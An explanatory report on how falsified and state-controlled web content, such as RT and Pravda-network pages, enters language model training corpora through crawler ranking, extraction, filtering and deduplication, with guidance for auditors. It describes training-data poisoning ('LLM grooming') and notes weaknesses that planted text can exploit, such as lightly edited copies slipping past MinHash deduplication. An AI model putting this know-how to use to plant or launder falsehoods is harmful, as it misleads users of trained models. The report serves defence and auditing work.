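# Domain authority and falsified content in the training data of language models

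## What domain authority is and how a web page becomes training text

Domain authority is a website's standing with search engines and with web crawlers, the programs that collect pages automatically. Both estimate it mostly from backlinks, which are links to the site from other websites. When a site has high standing, its pages appear nearer the top of search results and crawlers revisit it more often. Domain authority also matters for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because companies train them on text that crawlers have collected from the web.

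People who want a false claim to look credible have long exploited the way search engines rank pages, and some now target language models too. They publish planted content, which is false text meant to pass as credible information to machines or people. It can reach a model through the training corpus, the filtered collection of text on which the model first learns, or through a web search that a chatbot runs while it composes an answer. Links and copies show that a text has received attention, and a false text can have many of both.

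### One false claim, from web page to answer

In January 2023 RT, a Russian state broadcaster, published an article that promoted a false Kremlin claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The article's later history is a central case in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

After a page is published, web crawlers can copy it. Common Crawl, a non-profit, releases a public archive of web pages about once a month, and its crawler captured the RT article at least 17 times in 2023. *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data* (Burns, 2026) cites a Mozilla Foundation report in which 64% of 47 language models were trained on at least one filtered version of this archive.

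Next, extraction software strips the menus, advertisements and code from the captured page and keeps the running text. Quality filters, which are rules or small models, then discard pages that look like junk, and deduplication removes repeated copies of the same text. Meta, whose model DFRLab later tested, runs its own version of these steps, and outsiders cannot see what its filters did with this article.

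Then the developer trains a model on what remains. Training means adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next word. A model that meets a passage often enough can end up able to recite it. DFRLab checked for this with a completion test, giving the opening sentence of the article to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with a knowledge cut-off of December 2023. The model supplied the rest almost word for word. (A base model is one that its developer has trained on web text and has not yet tuned to act as an assistant.)

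The last stage is the answer that a user reads, and the evidence about this particular article does not extend that far. DFRLab showed a base model continuing a text, not a chatbot repeating the claim to someone who asked about it. The closest evidence on answers comes from *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an audit in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. In April 2025, its researchers asked four chatbots narrow questions about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. Twenty of the answers referred to websites of the Pravda network, a pro-Kremlin group of sites that republishes other outlets' material. The chatbots could search the web, so they may well have found the links that day rather than learned them in training.

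The completion is good evidence that the text was in Meta's corpus, but weaker evidence of how it got there. Other sites may also have carried RT's article, and DFRLab presents the heavy archiving only as the likely cause of the memorisation.

Two other operations in the same audit fared worse. "Reliable Russian News", an outlet of the Russian campaign that researchers call Doppelgänger, had nearly 10,000 pages in Common Crawl from 2023, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of its content. Meta's filters may have removed the pages, or the model may have trained on them but seen each one too seldom to memorise it; a completion test cannot show which. The other operation was Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms that distributes state media under other names. Common Crawl did not capture the text of its pages because they load it with browser scripts, which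 the crawler does not run. It did capture press releases on the same domains, which were in plain HTML, and the model completed one of them, about a Chinese state television documentary on the Iraq War, almost verbatim.

Judging whether planted content has reached a corpus or a model therefore requires answering several separate questions, because a yes to one does not answer the next. Did the crawler capture the page, and how often? Did the text survive extraction and filtering? Can a search of the finished corpus find it, including reworded copies? Does the model behave differently because of it? At which point could a developer have kept it out with the least effort?

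### Links as votes

Early search engines ranked a page mainly by how well its words matched the query. Page owners could therefore raise their rankings by repeating the right words, and for a common query thousands of pages matched about equally well. Links from other people's sites are harder to arrange. Google's founders treated each link as a vote and gave more weight to votes from pages that had themselves attracted many links. They named the resulting score PageRank. The technology journalist Seth Weintraub credits it with setting Google apart from its many competitors in the 1990s (*What ever happened to PageRank?*, 2011). PageRank in effect combined the judgments of unconnected site owners, which Google could collect by crawling the web.

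Links are easy to create, which makes them easy to abuse. Weintraub describes publishers who ran networks of sites and linked them to each other to game the search engines. Two Google engineers described another problem, content farms, in calls whose notes became exhibits in the US government's antitrust case over search. Pandu Nayak explained in the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) that advertisers built large websites full of useless articles to draw search traffic, at a time when Google judged a page's quality partly by how many other pages linked to it. Hyung-Jin Kim said in the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) that the farms paid students 50 cents an article and produced thousands of articles on each topic. Google started a page-quality team in response, around 2008 by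 Kim's estimate, and in 2012 it announced Penguin, a system to combat link spam.

In 2004 Zoltán Gyöngyi and Hector Garcia-Molina of Stanford, with Jan Pedersen of Yahoo, proposed TrustRank, an early remedy that still counted links as votes but let trust start only from sites that people had checked. People inspect a small set of sites by hand and mark the good ones as seeds. Trust then spreads outward along links and weakens with each step, on the assumption that good sites seldom link to spam. A link farm may contain a million pages that all link to each other and still receive almost no trust, because few paths lead into it from the seeds. Google seems to have adopted something similar. Kim described today's PageRank as a signal "relating to distance from a known good source", and Search Engine Journal connects the remark with a family of methods that rank sites by their link distance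 from trusted seeds. The method is vulnerable where its assumption fails, because anyone who obtains a link from a trusted site also obtains some of its trust.

PageRank and TrustRank both score a page by who links to it and ignore its content. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google observed in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015) that gossip websites mostly have high PageRank scores, though few people would call them reliable. They proposed scoring a source by its accuracy instead, which they defined as the probability that it gives the correct value for a fact, provided it gives any value. Software first extracts simple statements from web pages, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). The method has no list of correct answers to check these against, so it estimates the facts and the sources together. It counts a source as accurate if its facts are correct and a fact as correct if accurate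 sources state it, and it repeats the two estimates until they stop changing.

Much of Dong and colleagues' paper deals with errors made by the extraction software, which makes more mistakes than the websites do. In the paper's worked example, four pages give Obama's nationality as American and two as Kenyan, but the software's errors produce a tie, with twelve readings for each. Their model estimates the software's errors and the websites' errors separately, and they used it to score 119 million pages from 2.8 billion extracted facts.

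Copying is a harder problem. The basic model assumes that a source with accuracy A gives the true value with probability A and otherwise picks evenly among n wrong ones. If k equally accurate sources give one value and m give another, the odds between the two values are (nA / (1 − A)) raised to the power k − m. With A = 0.8, the method's default starting value, and ten possible wrong values, each extra source multiplies the odds by 40, so five sites against two give odds of 64,000 to 1. That is reasonable if all five sites got the value independently. If four of them copied the fifth, there is only one independent source against two, and the odds should be 40 to 1 the other way. The next round of the computation then raises the estimated accuracy of the copiers. Dong and colleagues noted that detecting copies across billions of web sources was still an open problem. They could start the process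 from facts in an established database, which helps on subjects the database covers.

The method also requires claims that can be written as short statements with one correct value. A story about a laboratory's secret purpose does not fit that form well. It is not publicly known whether Google ever ranked pages this way. Kim and Nayak both named PageRank as a working signal in 2025, and neither mentioned knowledge-based trust in the unredacted parts of the notes.

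### Three scores under one name

People use the phrase "domain authority" for scores that different organisations calculate for different purposes, and a good deal of confusion follows.

Google keeps the details of its ranking signals secret, and its staff have long denied that any one of them is an authority score. "We don't have anything like a website authority score," Google's John Mueller said in 2016, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: We Don't Have A Website Authority Signal Or Score*. Paul Haahr, a senior search engineer at Google, said in Search Engine Land's *How Google measures the authority of web pages* that Google uses many signals together to gauge authority. Mueller had also said that Google looks at a website overall for some things. Google explains in its public guide to its ranking systems that ranking works at the page level and site-wide signals contribute,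 but good site-wide signals do not lift every page on a site.

The antitrust case revealed some of what those answers left out. Google has a quality score, called Q* by its engineers, that uses PageRank as one of its inputs. Kim called it "hugely important even today" and said it was largely static and depended largely on the site rather than the query. In its opinion of 2 September 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia added that quality and popularity signals help Google decide how often to crawl a page. So the denials were true in a narrow sense. Google may have no score called "authority", but its quality score depends mostly on the site and takes links into account.

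Leaked Google documentation offers only limited evidence of how Google scores sites. In Hobo Web's *Topical authority*, a search consultant interprets one attribute as a default site score that gives a new page an initial advantage or disadvantage. That would fit Kim's account, but Kim also pointed out that the leaked documents lack the curves and thresholds needed to tell how much a given signal weighs.

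Domain Authority, when capitalized, is a commercial score from 1 to 100 that Moz, a search-marketing software company, calculates from its own index of links to predict how well a site will rank. An agency that promises to raise a client's Domain Authority is promising to raise Moz's estimate. Google does not use third-party reputation scores, according to Swipe Insight's *Google Updates Search Ranking Systems Documentation with Site-Level Signal Clarification* (2024), a brief trade summary.

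Each month, Common Crawl publishes two link scores, PageRank and harmonic centrality, for between 94 and 163 million domains. Harmonic centrality is high when many sites can reach a site in few link steps. Burns, who works for Common Crawl, confirms that these scores guide its crawler, and reasons that well-connected domains therefore make up more of the training data. Whether they do depends on what each developer removes through filtering and deduplication. Still, for someone assessing a suspicious site, these are the publicly available scores closest to the training pipeline, and Moz's figure is at best a rough substitute.

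### Training data and live search

A chatbot's weights store what it learned in training, up to a cut-off date, with no dependable record of which page each piece of information came from. In live search, the chatbot fetches web pages while it answers and bases its reply on them. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, using the industry term "grounding", found that chatbots now do this routinely. For example, Nayak explained in the U.S. Department of Justice exhibit that Google's Gemini app can ground its answers through an internal Google search product.

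A site's standing can matter on both routes, because live search often starts from a search engine's ranking. Burns cites preliminary figures from the marketer Brie Moreau, in which a page ranked first on Google has a 46–48% chance of being cited by an AI system, compared with about 19–20% for a page ranked tenth. This is a correlation, and the page ranked first may be cited more often because it answers the question better.

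The two routes differ most in how falsehoods can be removed. A developer who learns that a chatbot's live search is drawing falsehoods from a site can block the domain, as DFRLab notes. The block is incomplete, since propagandists register new domains and other sites carry copies, but it takes effect quickly and costs little. Once a model has been trained on the material, blocking the site no longer removes it. DFRLab holds that only a full and very expensive retraining can. That is a little too strong as practical advice, because a developer can also tune a model to reject a particular claim, or screen its answers. These measures suppress the claim without removing it, and a differently worded question may bring it back. With a model like Llama, whose weights anyone can download, they also don't affect the copies people have already downloaded.

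### False text and slanted text

Much of what a government would like to see in a training corpus is accurate. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) collected 118 million state media articles from existing training corpora. Its "state media" category ranges from editorially independent broadcasters such as the BBC to controlled ones such as RT. The labels describe who controls the newsroom, not whether a given article is true. On the war in Ukraine, Russian outlets stress who holds territory in fact and Ukrainian outlets stress who holds it in law, and both can do so without saying anything false.

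State media of every kind made up only 0.19% of English pages in the 2025 crawls that Li and colleagues examined, but the share of those pages from controlled outlets had risen from 39% in 2013 to 93%. The last jump, from late 2024, happened largely because independent outlets began to block crawlers. Li and colleagues applied 2025 labels to every year, and those labels newly count the American government's foreign broadcasters as controlled. With 2022 labels, the share still rises from 33% to 82%. State media make up a much larger share of the text in languages with little text online. They supply 17.8% of all the Uyghur web text in the corpus, and a little over half of that comes from controlled outlets.

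When Li and colleagues gave models a country's state media to read before a question about a territorial dispute, the answers shifted toward that country's claims. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports that government control of the media already affects model output through training data. Part of the evidence concerns Chinese state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government has scripted or selected for circulation. Fact-checking each page can catch falsehoods but miss slant, because a corpus in which every article passes can still favor one side if articles from the other side are few or missing.

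### LLM grooming and data voids

In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, introduced the term "LLM grooming" for publishing propaganda in bulk so that language models absorb or retrieve it. The group applied the term to the Pravda network. *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), the group's report, argues that the network's intended readers are probably machines, because its sites publish many copied articles yet have no search function and barely scroll. Grooming that targets training data is a form of data poisoning, which means deliberately placing text in that data to change a model's behaviour. The term implies intent, which in this case is inferred. The report also suggests two other motives, saturating the web and making a claim feel true through repetition, and says all three could operate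 together.

*Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) uses the term "data void" for search queries on which the available information is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". A data void can arise without anyone deliberately creating it. Hardly anyone had searched for Sutherland Springs, a small town in Texas, before a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. While reliable reports were still scarce, manipulators on Twitter and Reddit linked the town's name to "Antifa", and within hours the link appeared on the first page of search results and in the search box's automatic suggestions.

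Grooming and data voids are competing explanations of why chatbots cite propaganda. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* examined 416 answers from four chatbots available in spring 2025. Only 21 supported a false claim and 34 referred to Pravda sites, nearly all in reply to questions so narrow that mainstream outlets had not covered them. The researchers argued that successful grooming would have shown up across every kind of question, so data voids were the better explanation. The numbers are reassuring for ordinary use, but the argument is weaker because a propagandist who deliberately fills empty subjects would produce the same pattern, and the researchers acknowledge that someone can create a void artificially. A test of chatbots with web access on a single day also reveals little about what later models will have absorbed in training.

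Removing malicious pages from search results does not work well against data voids. Golebiewski and boyd warned that new malicious pages easily replace the ones a search engine removes, unless someone has written something better for it to find.

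## How crawlers choose which sites to collect

A false page can enter a training corpus only if a crawler fetches it, and no crawler can fetch everything. Sebastian Nagel, an engineer at Common Crawl, reported in *Common Crawl* (2023) that its average monthly crawl captures 3 billion pages, which link to more than 25 billion different addresses. To avoid overloading a host, the crawler waits at least five seconds between requests to it, so it can fetch at most about 17,000 pages a day from each host.

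A larger crawl is not necessarily better. Common Crawl's director, interviewed by Stefan Baack for *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (2024), expected quality to drop if the crawl grew tenfold, because the extra pages would come from lower-ranked sites and include more junk.

A crawler has to choose among addresses before fetching them. It can use links as a guide, because the pages it has already fetched contain links to others, and counting those links takes much less work than fetching the pages they lead to.

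### Two ways to score a site

PageRank gives a site a share of the score of every site that links to it:

PageRank(x) = (1 − α)/n + α × Σ PageRank(y)/L(y)

The sum runs over every site y that links to x. L(y) is the number of sites that y links to, and n is the number of sites in the graph. The damping factor α is usually 0.85, the value Google's founders suggested, according to *PageRank as a Function of the Damping Factor* by Boldi, Santini and Vigna. The first term gives every site a small minimum score even if no other site links to it.

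Boldi and Vigna (2013), in *Axioms for Centrality*, proposed harmonic centrality, which depends only on distance:

Harmonic centrality(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x)

The sum runs over all other sites y, and d(y, x) is the number of links on the shortest path from y to x. A site that links directly to x adds 1, a site two links away adds 1/2, and a site with no path to x adds nothing.

If two isolated sites, which nobody links to, both link to a new site, the new site scores 2, because each is one step away. If a single hub links to it instead, and three other sites link to the hub, the hub adds 1 and the three sites, each two steps away, add 1/2 each, so the new site scores 1 + 3 × 1/2 = 2.5. One careless citation by a central site can therefore raise a site's score more than several links from isolated sites. If a million sites link to the hub, its one link adds 500,001 to the new site's score, as much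 as direct links from about half a million isolated domains.

PageRank can reverse the result. If the minimum score, (1 − α)/n, is one unit, α is 0.85, and each small site has only one outgoing link, then links from the two isolated sites give the new site a score of 1 + 0.85 × 2 = 2.7 units. The hub's own score is 1 + 0.85 × 3 = 3.55 units. If the hub links only to the new site, the new site scores about 4 units, but if it links to ten sites, the new site receives only a tenth of the hub's contribution and scores about 1.3. Under harmonic centrality, a link from the hub is worth the same whether the hub links to one site or thousands.

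Common Crawl considers harmonic centrality harder to manipulate than PageRank, which link farms can inflate. The example partly supports this. Common Crawl ranks whole domains, so a thousand subdomains of one domain count as a single site, and even a farm with thousands of domains adds little compared with one link from a real hub. But that also makes the hub's link a more valuable target. Boldi and Vigna also showed that under harmonic centrality a new link always raises the score of the site it points to, even if the link comes from a spam site.

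Some descriptions reverse the direction of the measure. Burns describes a high-scoring domain as one that can reach many others in few steps, whereas Boldi and Vigna count the steps from the others to it. A site's outgoing links therefore don't affect its own score, although under Burns's description a site could raise its score just by linking to hubs.

### From a rank to archived pages

Common Crawl has relied on harmonic centrality since 2017. It used PageRank in its early years, then worked from lists of addresses donated mainly by the search engine blekko, and needed a replacement as the donations dwindled. When Common Crawl (2017) released its first in-house link graph, it described the new ranking as having "less influence from spam".

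A domain's rank sets how many of its pages the crawler may take. Under the limits Nagel gave for 2022, a top domain could have up to 35 million addresses across 500,000 subdomains. A domain ranked below 64 million, or one the crawler had never seen, could have up to 1,000 addresses across six subdomains. The limits for domains in between followed a logarithmic scale. Allison (2024) asked a question in *URL seeds?*, and Nagel replied that year that the approach was still the same apart from minor changes to weights and thresholds.

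Within those limits, each address competes on a score of its own. Nagel explained the calculation in an answer to Thrush (2022), in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*:

1. Start with the page's score, which derives from its domain's rank.
2. Add a little for every day since the last fetch, and more if the crawler has never fetched the page.
3. Subtract a little for every day since the crawler last saw the address.
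4. Subtract a penalty if the page was missing or unchanged last time.
5. Drop every address below a threshold, then take the highest scores from each domain until it reaches its limit.

A small number of pages score so highly that they appear in almost every crawl. Lower-ranked pages enter a crawl only when the bonus for elapsed days lifts their scores over the threshold, which varies with the monthly quota. The crawl engineer told Baack that about half of the addresses in each crawl have been in an earlier one.

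For planted content, the lower limit matters as much as the upper one, because a low rank restricts a site without excluding it. An operation that spreads its pages over many domains gets a separate allowance for each. In October 2017, for example, the crawler collected 56 million pages, 1.5% of that month's crawl, from a cluster of linked spam sites spanning 70,000 domains.

Common Crawl responded by limiting subdomains and blocking the worst clusters, which it recognises by a mismatch between rank and size. In 2021, for example, one domain had almost a million subdomains but ranked only around 34 millionth. Blogspot had more than 5 million subdomains, but it ranked 24th, as expected for a popular blogging service. After identifying a few members of a cluster, the engineers find the rest by looking for a group of sites that can all reach one another through links.

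These rules check the shape of the link graph, so a propaganda site with ordinary links and few subdomains would pass. Nagel has also tried TrustRank, which spreads trust from hand-checked sites, and a reverse version that spreads distrust from known spam. In December 2025, replying to Bertasi (2025) in *Page Rank in 2025*, Nagel wrote that both methods need very clean starting lists. Nagel said these are hard to get because large, good domains sometimes link to spam, and a spam site that exists one month may be gone the next.

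### From archived copies to answers

Burns reasoned that well-connected domains make up more of the training data, and some search marketers suspect that models therefore come to favour them.

Common Crawl's engineers have documented that it archives more pages from high-ranking domains. The evidence that this affects language models' answers is only a correlation. Facebook, Google, YouTube and Wikipedia top Common Crawl's ranking, and language models cite them often. Burns thinks the main reason models cite these sites is probably their genuine authority, and lists their heavy presence in training data as a possible contributor.

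Facebook does not fit the theory well. It ranks high because so many sites link to it, but Baack points out that it has long blocked Common Crawl's crawler. A large number of Facebook pages in the archive is therefore unlikely to be the reason models cite the site.

### Choosing pages by their value for training

Link scores are a poor guide to good training text. Developers often discard more than 90% of the raw pages they take from web crawls. In *CRAW4LLM*, Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025) tested a crawler meant to avoid collecting most of those discarded pages. It scores each page it discovers with a small model like those developers already use to filter web text, then follows the links on the highest-scoring pages first.

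Yu and colleagues simulated crawling on a stored copy of 900 million English web pages. They had several crawlers collect 20 million pages each, trained a small language model on each collection and compared the models on 23 tasks. The reference for comparison was a model trained on pages from the top-rated tenth of all 900 million. The model trained on CRAW4LLM's pages reached 95% of the reference model's score. The model trained on pages chosen by their number of incoming links reached 70%, which was lower than the 78% for pages chosen at random.

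The link-based crawler would have to collect an estimated 96 million pages to match CRAW4LLM, which needed only 21% as many, or 48% counting every page it visited. The second figure better reflects the saving, because CRAW4LLM must fetch a page before it can score it. The link-based crawler in the test used a simple count of incoming links, so the result does not show how Common Crawl's own method would have performed.

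If developers adopted this approach, link farms would lose much of their value. But the scoring model estimates how useful a text is for training, not whether it is true. A crawler could therefore collect a fluent but false article on an obscure site before a clumsy but accurate one on a site with thousands of backlinks.

### Pages that a crawler cannot or may not read

Site owners can ask crawlers to stay out with robots.txt, a file at the root of a website that lists which crawlers may fetch which parts of it. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, will stop crawling a site if a two-line rule in the file names it and disallows "/", according to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Owners can also ask it to slow down. Compliance is voluntary. Any crawler can call itself CCBot, so Common Crawl publishes the network addresses that the real one uses. If a site has no robots.txt file, crawlers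 may treat the whole site as open.

A site's robots.txt file can also point crawlers to a sitemap, a list of the site's pages. Common Crawl's own robots.txt admits every crawler, excludes search-result pages and gives the address of a sitemap. Sitemaps let a crawler find pages that nobody links to, but they help prominent sites most, because Common Crawl always samples the sitemaps of top-ranking domains and only sometimes samples those of lower-ranked ones. Site owners can also mark individual links "nofollow" to keep search engines from counting them in the linked site's favour, and CCBot currently honours that mark too.

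Some pages are open to the crawler but yield no text. The Glassbridge sites, for example, load their articles with JavaScript, which CCBot does not run. Long pages can also be missing their endings, because Common Crawl cut pages off at 1 megabyte until March 2025 and now cuts them off at 5. An investigator who wants to know what a crawler could have collected should therefore read the archived copy, not the live page in a browser.

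### Who shuts the crawlers out

Reliable news sites bar AI crawlers far more often than unreliable ones do. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which assesses news outlets. They checked each site's robots.txt for rules about 63 AI crawlers, including CCBot, which they counted because AI companies use its archive.

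Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones completely barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The reputable sites named 15.5 AI crawlers on average, and the misinformation sites named fewer than one. Misinformation sites were also less likely to have the file (74%, compared with 96% of reputable sites).

To see how the gap had developed, Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues took six snapshots from the Internet Archive, four months apart. In September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced its crawler GPTBot, 23% of reputable sites barred at least one AI crawler. By January 2024 half of them did, and by May 2025 nearly 60%. Misinformation sites went from 4.6% to 9.2% over the whole period. The figures for CCBot alone matter most for Common Crawl:

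| Snapshot | Reputable sites barring CCBot | Misinformation sites barring CCBot |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| January 2024 | 32.8% | 1.2% |
| May 2024 | 40.6% | 0.8% |
| September 2024 | 42.9% | 1.1% |
| January 2025 | 47.9% | 2.8% |
| May 2025 | 48.3% | 3.1% |

Reputable sites may limit AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do because they are more popular and have more staff to manage those limits. Popularity does not seem to explain the whole difference, though. Fourteen working misinformation sites were among the 10,000 most visited sites on the web, and ten of them placed no limits on AI crawlers.

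A better reason for caution is that a server can also refuse requests from crawlers it recognises by name, regardless of its robots.txt file. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested this by requesting each homepage under the names of two crawlers associated with Anthropic. Reputable and misinformation sites refused one of them, ClaudeBot, at almost the same rate (24.8% and 25.6%), but reputable sites were more likely to refuse both crawlers (16.9% against 9.8%). So misinformation sites are less open than their robots.txt files suggest, at least to ClaudeBot. The test did not include CCBot.

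Misinformation sites make up 13% of the sites in the study that had a robots.txt file. If sites barred CCBot at the May 2025 rates and all of those sites dropped out, misinformation sites would make up about 23% of the remainder. This illustrates the likely effect of blocking on the mix of text, but the figures are shares of sites on a selected list, not of the text on the web. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not examine any training data.

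Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, used the same ratings organisation and found a similar gap, with 55.4% of highly factual outlets blocking GPTBot against 3.7% of the least factual. They also compared the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, a filtered English corpus built from Common Crawl, and found that the share of text from highly factual outlets had fallen from 0.46% to 0.26%. They do not claim that blocking caused the fall, and some of it may have come before 2023, when few sites blocked AI crawlers. The share of FineWeb text that a scoring model rated as educational, however, rose slightly, from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

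Blocking also does not remove pages collected in earlier crawls. More than a fifth of the text that FineWeb's educational subset drew from pre-2024 crawls came from domains that now bar CCBot. A developer who uses the whole archive therefore still has years of good journalism, but less and less of it covers recent events, so false accounts of those events compete with fewer reliable ones. Developers with licences have better access to recent journalism. Le Monde and the Washington Post, for example, bar other AI crawlers but admit OpenAI's.

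### Checking a domain's history

An auditor who suspects a site can start by checking how its rank has changed over time. Common Crawl offers a free lookup tool (*Web Graph Statistics Gets a Proper Upgrade*, 2026), but it covers only domains that have reached the top 1,000, which few suspicious sites do. CC rank checker, an independent site that uses the same data, covers the top 10 million domains in each of 16 releases since 2023 (*Domain rankings by harmonic centrality and PageRank*, 2026).

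A sudden jump in rank is worth investigating, but it is weak evidence by itself. Between September and October 2026, helpscout.com, the site of a customer-support software company, rose from about 88,000th to 2,239th, and a Philippine government site rose from about 58,000th to 1,555th. Other domains fell just as far, many of them from around 1,700th to around 96,000th. Because so many sites moved between the same two ranges of ranks, the most likely cause is that a few links from very central sites appeared in the data or dropped out of it.

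The data changes a good deal from one release to the next. Common Crawl's graph fell from 6.2 billion links in December 2025 to 1.8 billion in October 2026, although the number of domains rose slightly. CC rank checker advises looking at the trend over several releases. Comparing a site with similar ones over the same months also helps, because a change in coverage should shift many of their ranks together.

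If the jump still looks odd, the auditor should find out which links caused it. A free tool described in PyPI's *Python interface to CommonCrawl's 93M domain webgraph* lists every domain that links to a given one. If there is a single new link from a newspaper or a university, the auditor should check the page that contains it. Hundreds of new links from obscure domains that also link to each other suggest a link farm.

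The second record to check is the number of captures. Common Crawl's index server lists which of a domain's pages are in each crawl. Crawls vary in size, so the auditor should divide the domain's count by the total for that crawl, which Common Crawl publishes in its monthly statistics. Common Crawl computes each ranking from three crawls and uses it to steer the next three, so a rise in captures caused by better links should follow a rise in rank. If captures rose but the rank did not, the reason may be new subdomains or a new sitemap.

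An auditor should group captures by address and by crawl before treating a high number of them as a sign of a site's standing. Nagel told Stegrell (2023), in *Mixture of questions*, that each address appears only once in a crawl's fetch list and that redirects produce few duplicates. Common Crawl releases at most about twelve main crawls a year, yet DFRLab counted at least 17 captures of RT's article on biological laboratories in 2023. The article was probably available at more than one address, or some of the captures came from Common Crawl's separate news crawl, which model developers use much less.

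If Common Crawl has no pages from a site, an auditor can check the separate archives where it keeps robots.txt files and failed requests to see whether the site barred the crawler or returned an error. Common Crawl does not publish its database of addresses that it knew about but never tried to fetch. A site missing from Common Crawl may still be in a model's training data, because Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI run their own crawlers.

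## What the filters keep, and why they do not test for truth

Many companies keep secret how they filter crawled pages, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes the data and code behind its Olmo models, so outsiders can follow a page through each step. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team built Dolma 3, the corpus for that year's models. They started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases, dating from 2013 to 2024. Simple rules cut these to 38.7 billion, and deduplication to 9.7 billion. A small model then scored the remaining documents, and the team dropped the lowest-scoring 40% on each topic.

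The filters remove text that is broken, repeated or unlike the text developers want. None of them compares a claim with evidence, so they can keep a false article that has none of these faults.

### Rules for broken pages

Ettinger and colleagues first extracted each page's running text with a tool called Resiliparse. Developers judge such tools by the quality of the models trained on their output. *DataComp-LM* (DCLM; Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared many ways of filtering web text by training the same kind of model on each resulting corpus. Text from Resiliparse and one other dedicated tool produced better models than the plain-text files that Common Crawl supplies. The choice of tool also determines whether readers' comments stay in the text with the article.

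A series of rules then removed about 85% of the documents:

| Reason for removal | Share of the original documents |
|---|---|
| Banned word in the page's address | 0.9% |
| Too short or too long | 40.4% |
| Too many symbols or too few letters | 22.1% |
| Repetition within the page | 12.5% |
| Little left after deleting stock phrases and number-heavy lines | 2.8% |
| Not in English | 2.4% |
| Too few sentences, or too many odd ones | 3.7% |

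Each rule applied only to documents that had passed the earlier ones, so most of these shares depend on the order of the rules. The address rule came first, so its 0.9% share includes everything it caught. It targets spam and pornography, not unreliable news, although a developer could add propaganda sites to the same list.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), at the company Hugging Face, chose some of FineWeb's rules by experiment. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, they measured more than 50 properties of good and bad web text and kept the three rules that most improved a test model. These rules drop a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. They would probably remove a bare list of products, but they would keep a fabricated news report written in ordinary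 paragraphs.

Rule-based filters let through even worthless text if its grammar is sound. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish language model, reports that such filters leave in pages of gambling, advertising and search-engine marketing. The model's developers found no ready-made quality classifier for Turkish, so they had to build one. For languages without such a classifier, corpus builders have only the rules.

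### Copies within one crawl and across all of them

Text that appears in many places can count for more in a corpus, depending on how many copies deduplication removes. Identical documents are easy to find, but copies of an article on two sites usually differ slightly, if only in their headers and footers. To find these near-copies, software splits each document into overlapping runs of five words. The similarity of two documents is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in the two combined.

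Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take too long. A method called MinHash therefore reduces each document to a short list of numbers, built so that the chance of two documents agreeing on any one number equals their similarity. FineWeb uses 112 numbers in 14 groups of eight and treats two documents as copies if they agree on a whole group. For documents with similarity s, the probability of a match is

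1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The software detects 92% of matches at a similarity of 0.8, 77% at 0.75 and 21% at 0.6. If a newspaper changes one word in every twenty of an agency report, each change breaks five of the five-word runs. The two versions then share three quarters of their runs, which gives a similarity of 0.75/1.25 = 0.6, and the software would miss the match about four times out of five. It can miss lightly edited copies of a false story in the same way.

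The builder must also decide where to look for copies. Penedo and colleagues expected that removing copies across all 96 crawls they used would work best. They worked back from the newest crawl, removing from each crawl any text they had already kept from a newer one. The oldest crawls lost up to 90% of their text. A model trained on the remaining 4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) was hardly better than one trained with the copies left in.

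To find out why, they trained two models on text from a 2013 crawl, one on the tenth that had survived and the other on the text they had removed, after clearing duplicates within it. The model trained on the removed text was better. The surviving text contained more advertisements, keyword lists and bad formatting, probably because good pages stay online and reappear in many crawls, while much junk appears only once. Removing duplicates across all crawls therefore reduces a good page to one copy and leaves that junk untouched.

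Penedo and colleagues therefore removed copies only within each crawl, which left 20 trillion tokens and produced a better model. *InfiMM-WebMath-40B* (2024), which presents a mathematics corpus, describes a compromise in which copies were removed within each crawl and then between neighbouring crawls.

Deduplicating each crawl separately preserves an advantage for sites with high domain authority. A page that Common Crawl captures in ten crawls can enter the corpus ten times, and the crawler returns most reliably to high-scoring pages. Li and colleagues collected 118 million state media articles from FineWeb and its multilingual companion. Only 58 million would remain if they removed copies across the whole corpus, so each article appears about twice on average. The smaller number is a better measure of how much state media wrote, but the larger one better reflects how much of it would be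 in a model's training data.

Dolma 3 uses a stricter method. Ettinger and colleagues removed identical documents across all 104 crawls, which eliminated two thirds of what the rules had left. Then they removed near-copies, and finally repeated passages of 500 bytes or more in otherwise different documents. But they searched for near-copies separately in each of 32 parts of the corpus. If documents went into the parts at random, ten lightly edited versions of a story would leave about nine survivors, because few would fall into the same part. A hundred versions would leave about 31. The method therefore limits mass repetition much better than small-scale repetition.

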